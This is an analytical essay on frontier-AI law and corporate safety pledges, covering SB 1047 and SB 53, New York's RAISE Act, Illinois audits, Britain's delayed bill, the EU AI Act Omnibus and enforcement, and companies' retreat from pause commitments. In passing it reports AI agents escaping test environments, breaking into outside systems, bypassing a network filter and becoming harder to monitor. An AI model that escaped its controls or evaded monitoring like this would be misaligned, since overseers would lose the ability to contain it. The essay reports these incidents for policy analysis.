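The biggest difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 may be what counts as an incident. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report a model that acted on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of its controls, if either demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 covers stolen or altered models and loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe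 materially more likely. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so it would probably count only under this last description. It would have qualified much more easily under SB 1047.

SB 53 does have one strong clause, which requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. The attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. This makes a legal duty of a promise that a company could once drop quietly, although the company still writes the promise and can make it modest.

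### The expert report and the September amendments

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a study of frontier AI regulation. Their June 2025 report gave him the evidence he had asked for, and it gave Wiener ideas the governor would find hard to dismiss. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis written just before the final votes, traces the bill's rules on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers to that report.

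The legislature departed from the report on some points. The report supported independent evaluation, and an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but amendments of 5 September removed that requirement. The report also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. The amendments kept such a threshold and raised it from $100 million to $500 million in revenue. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors and ended the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered.

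According to the staff analysis, legislators made these changes to address opposition concerns. So where the bill's opponents disagreed with the report about audits, legislators sided with the opponents. The report probably mattered most as political cover for a governor who had said he favoured regulation and then vetoed it.

Newsom's circumstances had also changed. In his veto message, he cited the national security guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and said a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act. A year later, Biden's order had been revoked and Congress still had not acted. When Newsom signed SB 53, he stressed "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

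### Anthropic's support and the trade groups' objections

Anthropic told Newsom in August 2024 that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain. It endorsed SB 53 outright. In a letter that the committee reproduced, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many of its rivals already followed, and would avoid the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the 2024 bill. It argued that, without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety work and disclosures.

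This argument is reasonable, because a company that expects to publish its test results anyway loses little from a law that makes its competitors publish theirs. Anthropic also said the bill put into practice the experts' principle of "trust but verify", which is harder to accept because the amendments had removed the audits that would have provided most of the verification.

Most trade groups still objected to SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Those three objected to a $1 million fine "for a possible paperwork error" and wanted at least 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. They also complained that the bill exempted small developers, quoting the experts' warning about DeepSeek to support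 this.

That last objection may have been sincere, since it repeats a point from Newsom's veto. But a law that covered small developers would also have had many more opponents, and they would have attracted sympathy.

The industry was therefore divided over SB 53, and the companies the bill covered had little to lose from it. The Senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

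We can't say how much each of these changes mattered, because the bill was weakened in the same year that the report came out and the federal government withdrew. I still think the bill's contents mattered most, but the evidence doesn't show that Newsom would have vetoed any tougher bill, because legislators removed the audit requirement before the bill reached him.

### New York's bargain after the vote

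New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it in the next session, through a "chapter amendment". Hochul could therefore negotiate changes to the RAISE Act after both chambers had passed it, whereas Newsom had to accept or veto SB 1047 as written.

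| | RAISE Act as passed | After the governor's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Defined mainly by the cost of training | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York and California both cut their maximum penalty for a first violation by 90%, based on the original penalties given by the California committee and the lower ones announced by Hochul's office. CSIS found that the final version of RAISE lacked the whistleblower protections in the first. However, the final version added loss of control to the risks that developers must consider, and it kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports that California had abandoned.

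CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect": once California had settled on a version that companies could accept, New York and Massachusetts moved towards it. Hochul had good reason to copy it, because she could tell supporters that New York had a frontier AI law and tell companies that they would face few new demands. As a result, California's September concessions probably weakened New York's law too, although nobody there had voted for them.

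### Illinois keeps the audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Unlike California's SB 53, it requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The two laws are otherwise mostly similar, with the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for reporting incidents.

Its auditors must write a report and identify where a developer has broken the rules, and they can face penalties themselves. CSIS worries that this could discourage the independent researchers who do much of this work today. The 2028 start gives auditors time to prepare and may also have made the audit requirement easier for companies to accept.

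Timing may have helped in another way. Illinois legislators approved the bill after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April, when it was harder to argue that nobody needed to check these models. But New York and California had dropped audits before that, so the evidence comes from only one state.

### Britain's missing bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech, which sets out a British government's plans for new laws, came 13 days after the election. It said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and the accompanying list of bills included none on AI.

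In November 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within the next year. His modest plan was to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the AI Safety Institute more independence from ministers. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill that also covered copyright.

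Ministers said publicly that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, with a medical regulator, for example, overseeing AI in medicine. This is a reasonable way to handle a faulty diagnostic tool but a poor substitute for the bill Labour had promised, which was about the companies that build the models.

On 14 September 2026, a week after the government published its update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee includes members of both Houses, but it can only make recommendations.

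### America, investment, copyright or low priority?

Chatham House attributes the delay to the first two of these. It writes that the government pledged regulation but "instead focused on securing US investment" and on a business environment closer to America's. This fits Lindblom's argument that governments avoid rules that might discourage investment. It may also partly explain why California legislated and Britain did not, since California already had the companies that Britain was trying to attract.

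Alignment with Washington can't fully explain why Britain didn't legislate, because its promise to do so had already weakened in July 2024, when Biden was president. Britain also resisted American pressure when it cared enough, and in 2025 it kept both its Online Safety Act and its digital services tax, which falls mainly on American technology companies. The tax raises money and many parents support online safety rules, whereas a frontier AI bill offered ministers neither revenue nor an obvious group of voters who would support it.

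The copyright dispute made the bill harder to introduce. In December 2024, the government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, and musicians and authors protested. The Lords then held up an unrelated data bill for weeks by repeatedly adding protections for copyright owners, before giving way in June 2025. Any AI bill would have given them another chance to add such protections. Kyle chose to put safety and copyright in one bill, so rules for a handful of developers had to wait for a settlement between technology companies and the creative industries. Obernolte and Trahan, by contrast, split their draft to get its safety rules through Congress.

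Low priority best explains the whole period. It accounts for the cautious King's Speech and for ministers' willingness to let first Washington and then copyright delay the bill. It is also the hardest explanation to disprove, because almost any delay can look like low priority afterwards. The evidence for alignment with Washington would be much stronger if ministers had published a draft and withdrawn it after American objections.

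Britain also had less to gain from legislating once California had acted. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks online, where British officials can read them too. A similar British law would have added little to what was already public, though it could have given the government incident reports, which developers send to California in confidence. California's law does not excuse the first 14 months of British delay, which came before SB 53 was enacted.

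### More vetoes, but more people who can start a bill

The veto-player explanation fails to predict the outcome in Britain, where the government could have passed a bill and didn't. It better explains the content of the American laws. After Newsom vetoed a bill in California, a much weaker one followed, and in New York Hochul obtained a weaker law without using her veto. In both states the governor's power affected what the law contained more than whether one passed.

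The three state laws require companies to disclose what they do, and in Illinois to let outsiders audit it, but none requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. SB 1047 and RAISE contained bans on releasing dangerous models, but neither ban became law. Light requirements are not enough to get a law passed, though. Kyle's original plan was about as light as SB 53, since it would mostly have made existing agreements binding, and it did not become law.

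Political will, if defined specifically, explains more in Britain than in America. In Britain, the few people who could have passed a law were easy to identify, and nobody else could have stopped them for long. They had named a problem in their manifesto but never gave any one solution enough of Parliament's time. In California, saying that Newsom lacked the will in 2024 and had it in 2025 would overlook how much the bill had changed.

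State legislators could also advance a bill without the executive's support. Wiener didn't need Newsom's permission to introduce SB 1047 and get it through both chambers, which forced Newsom to make a decision in public. After Newsom vetoed it, Wiener could write another bill. In Britain, the government controls most of the Commons timetable, so a bill without its support rarely becomes law. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced an AI regulation bill in the Lords in March 2025, but he could not make ministers find time for it in the Commons.

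## What happens to AI rules after they are adopted?

Unlike Britain and Congress, the European Union succeeded in adopting binding rules for frontier models, as part of the AI Act in June 2024. Two years later, it amended the Act and postponed many of its other rules, six days before they were due to apply.

The postponed rules cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The rules for general-purpose models (the EU's legal term for models like those behind ChatGPT) stayed on schedule, and the EU began enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

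### Why laws come undone

Patashnik (2008), in *Reforms at Risk*, followed major American reforms after Congress had passed them and found that the political struggle continued. The majority that passes a law eventually loses power, while its opponents can regroup. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, he cited research finding that a federal programme has a 4–5% chance of changing substantially or ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 60–66% of programmes would still be intact after ten years.

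Opponents can defeat a law without repealing it. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman 2008), a review of Patashnik's book, describes what Patashnik calls smothering, in which a reform remains law while later policies destroy its purpose. In 2004, the political scientist Jacob Hacker described what he called policy drift, in which a rule stays the same but does less as the world changes. The American federal minimum wage, for example, has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and inflation has cut its value every year without a vote in Congress. Drift helps a law's opponents because they only have to block updates to it.

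AI rules are especially prone to drift. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, a law that applies above a fixed computing threshold will miss more of them.

Patashnik found that laws last longer when they create groups with a stake in them or lead companies to make investments that are hard to reverse. In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and R. Kent Weaver (2020) urged analysts to consider before adoption whether a policy will strengthen or undermine its own support. One warning sign is a combination of diffuse benefits and concentrated costs, which in Wilson's scheme already makes audit requirements for frontier AI hard to enact. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that it is hard to build a coalition around health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease. AI safety rules share this problem, since nobody will notice the cyberattack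 that an audit prevented. Their most reliable defenders may be the auditors and the companies that have already paid to comply.

### Biden's order and Colorado's law

Biden's Executive Order 14110 had little time to create such defenders. It required companies to report safety test results to the government for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this reporting regular, but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

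Trump could revoke Biden's executive order alone, but he would have needed Congress to repeal a statute. The vetoes that make a law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. In 2017, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers and still could not repeal Barack Obama's health-care law, although Congress later removed several of its main cost controls. The AI Safety Institute continued after Biden's order ended, perhaps partly because developers had signed testing agreements with it and found it useful.

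A statute can also fail before it takes effect, as one did in Colorado. In May 2024, Governor Jared Polis signed a law, not specific to frontier AI, requiring companies to guard against discrimination when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. Polis told legislators that he had reservations and asked them to improve the law before it took effect in February 2026. They met in a special session in August 2025 but could not agree on how to divide responsibility between the companies that build AI systems and those that use them, so they delayed the law until 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before its duties had ever applied, they replaced it with a weaker one.

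Democrats controlled Colorado throughout, so a change in party control cannot explain what happened. A delay is easier to vote for than a repeal because a legislator can still claim to support the law. But a delay also prevents support for the law from growing. By May 2026, no company had spent years complying with the Colorado law, and no rejected job applicant had used its protections.

### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

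The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI. ChatGPT came out while the Act was under negotiation. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, which other companies can adapt to many tasks. The Council, which represents the member governments, also had to agree.

In November, France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted to regulate applications and leave the models to codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. France had a promising developer, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and owned shares in it. The three countries have almost half of the EU's population, and with one more government they could have blocked the Act.

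Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to have systemic risk, a threshold that left out most European models at the time.

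Parliament won binding duties, and the three governments got a code of practice that would spell out how to meet them. The dispute over how strict the rules should be then moved to the drafting of the code. In February 2024, after the governments had approved the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which weakened the case for protecting it as an independent European rival to American companies.

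### Who wrote the code of practice?

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed independent experts to draft the code. Nearly a thousand people and organisations signed up to take part. The experts missed the May 2025 deadline and published the final version on 10 July. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act but must show its compliance in another way.

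Campaign groups complained that the drafters held workshops with the largest developers but not with other participants. The text did become weaker in places. Earlier drafts, for example, required an assessment of the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft made it optional.

Leaving the details until after adoption does not always favour the industry. The EU AI Act says only that developers must evaluate the most capable models, but the drafters of its code of practice added outside evaluators. The code kept this provision, with some exceptions, although California and New York dropped theirs.

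### What the Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. Negotiators agreed on a text in May 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments became law on 27 July. If they had not become law by 2 August, the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems would have started to apply.

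| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |

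*EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, stresses that the Omnibus did not defer the duties on general-purpose models. The Omnibus therefore did not delay Europe's frontier AI rules. It also added a ban on AI "nudification", which now applies and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports.

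The European Commission proposed one change that could weaken the frontier rules. In its explanatory memorandum, it asked to give up its power to make codes of practice generally valid across the EU. Without that power, it could not turn the voluntary code into a rule for companies like Meta that had refused to sign.

### Late standards or industry pressure?

The official explanation, given in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without a standard, the company has to work out for itself, for example, what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is for hiring software.

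The European Commission had asked for standards by April 2025, and governments were supposed to name their authorities by August of that year. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that both were late. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had at first opposed a delay to the AI Act but insisted that the standards had to be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*.

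In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the EU AI Act for two years. The Commission refused, but within five months it proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

Late standards explain only part of the package. The Commission also wanted to end two duties that did not depend on a missing standard: making sure staff understand AI, and registering certain systems that companies had themselves judged not to be high-risk. Parliament and the Council kept part of the first duty, so companies must still take measures to support AI literacy. The final deal also exempted machinery from some overlapping rules. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes this to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. A wiki is a weak source for that claim,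 but Germany does have a large machine-building industry to protect.

The Omnibus was also part of a wider effort to reduce regulation. A Council press release, EEAS's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*, lists ten such packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to chemicals. The Commission estimated that the AI package would save €297–433 million. It did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the changes were "technical in nature" and that there were no real options to compare. This argument is hard to accept because the Commission could have compared a general delay with one limited to systems that still lacked standards.

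The Commission's original proposal at least tied the delay to its stated cause. The high-risk duties would have started when standards or other support became available, or on the dates in the table, whichever came first. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates. Companies can plan around these, but they will get the full delay even if the standards arrive early.

The different treatment of high-risk systems and general-purpose models seems to favour the official explanation. The general-purpose rules took effect on time even though they bind OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of lobbyists. Those rules already had a code of practice and one central enforcer, while the high-risk rules needed technical standards and 27 sets of national authorities.

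However, governments that wanted to help their own industries would also have delayed the high-risk rules first. Those rules burden European manufacturers, banks and employers, whose governments sit in the Council, while the strictest general-purpose rules mainly burden American companies.

Companies could have benefited from a delay in the European AI standards that they had helped to cause, but there is no evidence that they slowed the work deliberately, and committees that need consensus are often late. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, found that more than half the members of the committee writing the standards came from companies or consultancies. In October 2025, it and LobbyControl, a group with the same aim, estimated that digital companies spent €151 million a year lobbying the EU, but that total covers every digital law.

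Postponement was probably so easy to agree on because the standards were late. Industry pressure better explains the exemptions and the changes unrelated to timing.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

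The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal information requests. In the first, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Companies can be fined for false or incomplete answers.

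On 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

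Several news outlets called this an investigation in October. But in November, Virkkunen said that enforcement always begins with requests for information and that an investigation could follow.

It is too soon to say that enforcement of the general-purpose rules has stalled, although there were no reports of a fine by early December. The EU's law on large online platforms, the Digital Services Act, provides a rough comparison. inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht* reports that the Commission has found preliminary violations in 20 cases and fined three companies since April 2023. The first fine, €120 million for X, came in December 2025, after 32 months. At that pace, the first fine for a general-purpose model would come in April 2029. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

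A staff shortage could turn that slow pace into a stall. Earlier in 2026, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office announced 38 more posts as enforcement began, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. That matches the Commission's estimate for the Omnibus that the office would need 53 people for its new tasks and could move 15 of them from other work, leaving 38 to add. But those tasks include supervising many AI systems that national authorities would otherwise have handled, so the new staff may have little time for frontier models.

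An open letter from three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to fund independent checks. As Uuk summarises it, the letter warned that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about their own models. The EU can weaken the Act without amending it if it doesn't fund people who can check those declarations.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

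The Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model, also raises the problem of drift. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. That exemption seemed sensible when a model in a laboratory could do little harm outside it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue the exemption puts such tests outside the Act. The Commission disagrees, at least in part. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules to the testing itself, but that the Act applies once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market.

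The Commission can point out that developers must reduce systemic risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. However, that duty falls on companies that have put a model with systemic risk on the market, and a model that escapes has not been put on the market in any ordinary sense. OpenAI sells other models in Europe, but a court would have to decide whether its duties for those models extend to an unreleased one. Under the Commission's interpretation, the Act would also apply only after an escape, too late to prevent it.

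The EU could amend the Act to cover dangerous internal tests explicitly. But governments and companies have just used one set of amendments to soften the Act, and they could ask for more concessions if it were reopened. Supporters of strict rules may therefore prefer to argue in court that the Act already covers these tests, even though that interpretation is doubtful. If they lose and are still afraid to reopen the Act, the gap will remain, much as Hacker's theory of drift predicts.

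## Do AI companies keep their voluntary safety commitments?

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the internal test from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, and no US federal law covers it. Companies still set the main limits on such tests themselves. They have kept many of their promises, especially the easy ones, but outsiders often cannot check whether a promise has been kept.

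### Scoring the White House pledges of 2023

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments range from testing models for dangerous abilities to using AI to address climate change. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

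In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies against 30 indicators taken word for word from the pledges, scoring each one 1 or 0. Two of them scored each case independently and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024.

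The 16 companies scored 52% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 39%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best; each met two of the three indicators.

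All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. This suggests that companies keep promises more reliably when doing so helps sell their products, though two of 30 indicators are too few to establish this.

### When silence counts as a broken promise

A company scored zero on an indicator if Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that it had complied. But only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could guard its model weights well, say nothing about it and get the same score as a company that left them unprotected. It might have a good reason to say nothing, since a detailed account of its defences would help a thief. The 17% therefore reflects secrecy as well as neglect, and the study can't separate the two.

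Some scores are too generous. The average score for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or images got the points automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 52% figure is therefore closer to the share of their promises that an outsider could confirm than to the minimum that companies did.

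The wording of the pledges also made them easy to keep. The companies promised bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report problems with their systems. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first pledges, found that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the companies' safety work, said that even this limited scheme arguably met the pledge.

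The scores also don't show that the pledges changed anything, because a company got full credit for work it was already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, partly to show what they did differently because of it.

### The newest grades for safety frameworks

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

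*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the 12 frameworks that existed against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most could have promised much more than they did, even if it may be unfair to hold a field as young as AI safety to the standards of a nuclear plant.

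These scores measure what companies promise, not whether they keep their promises. Many of the promises are too vague to break. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and nobody can prove that a company failed to consider something.

The most recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June.

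| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had no published framework at all.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders share its worries. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. A different panel might well have given higher grades. One of the index's findings is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. This finding depends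 much less on the panel's judgment, because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

### Two companies and a costly promise

Four rival companies retreated from the same promise, which is probably not a coincidence. A simple example with invented payoffs shows why each might retreat even if all four preferred a safer industry.

Suppose companies A and B each promise to delay their next model until they have finished an expensive safety programme. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

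| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaks its promise** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its promise, A gets 4 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 2 by breaking its own and 1 by keeping it. A therefore gets one more point by breaking its promise whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both break their promises and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept them.

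A penalty solves the problem if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught is more than 1. If outsiders notice only one broken promise in four, the penalty has to be more than 4, which is everything A could earn by cheating. California's SB 53 lets the state seek up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. If one point in the table is worth $100 million, the maximum fine is worth a hundredth of a point.

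Companies also deal with each other more than once. Suppose each keeps its promises until it catches the other cheating, and then stops for good. A company that cheats gains one point today and loses one point in every later round, so it does better by keeping its promises if the chance of another round is always above 50%. But this only works if the companies can see each other cheat, and much of what they promise to do happens inside their own laboratories.

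A company can also make its promise conditional on what its rivals do. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that these offers would take effect only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Nobody had said what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it. In the example, a conditional offer is sensible because both companies prefer 3 to 2, but a company gives up nothing by making the offer until someone can verify that the others have stopped.

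### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards as models crossed set levels of capability. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026.

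Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this did not prove that they were dangerous. The company had hoped that governments and rivals would act once a model crossed a threshold, but uncertain results were unlikely to persuade them. It also said that federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

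Anthropic also argues in the policy that if it slowed down and others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its position would closely match that of the company in the table that keeps its promise alone and gets 1. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, mention another problem with the old policy. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it.

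Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it described as public but not binding. It will adopt some stronger safeguards only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

The old pledge was weaker than it looked, because the second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that this clause was based on the assumption that another company had gone first, so Anthropic would add only a little to the danger. The new policy allows Anthropic to go first. I think this is the best of the criticisms, because it shows that the company did more than spell out an existing condition.

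thezvi accepts that it is better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it quietly later. His complaint is that people relied on it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them. Some people who worried about AI had accepted Anthropic's work on ever more capable models because they believed it would stop if it had to.

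Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but became more positive because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and they valued the new reports. They are still concerned that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that the new reports rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. If the real problem is that no company can realistically act alone, they think Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

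This was a stall after adoption, like Trump's repeal of Biden's order, except that Anthropic repealed its own rule.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months later, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work for safety reasons.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the part of its training that prepares models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

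OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate outside tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

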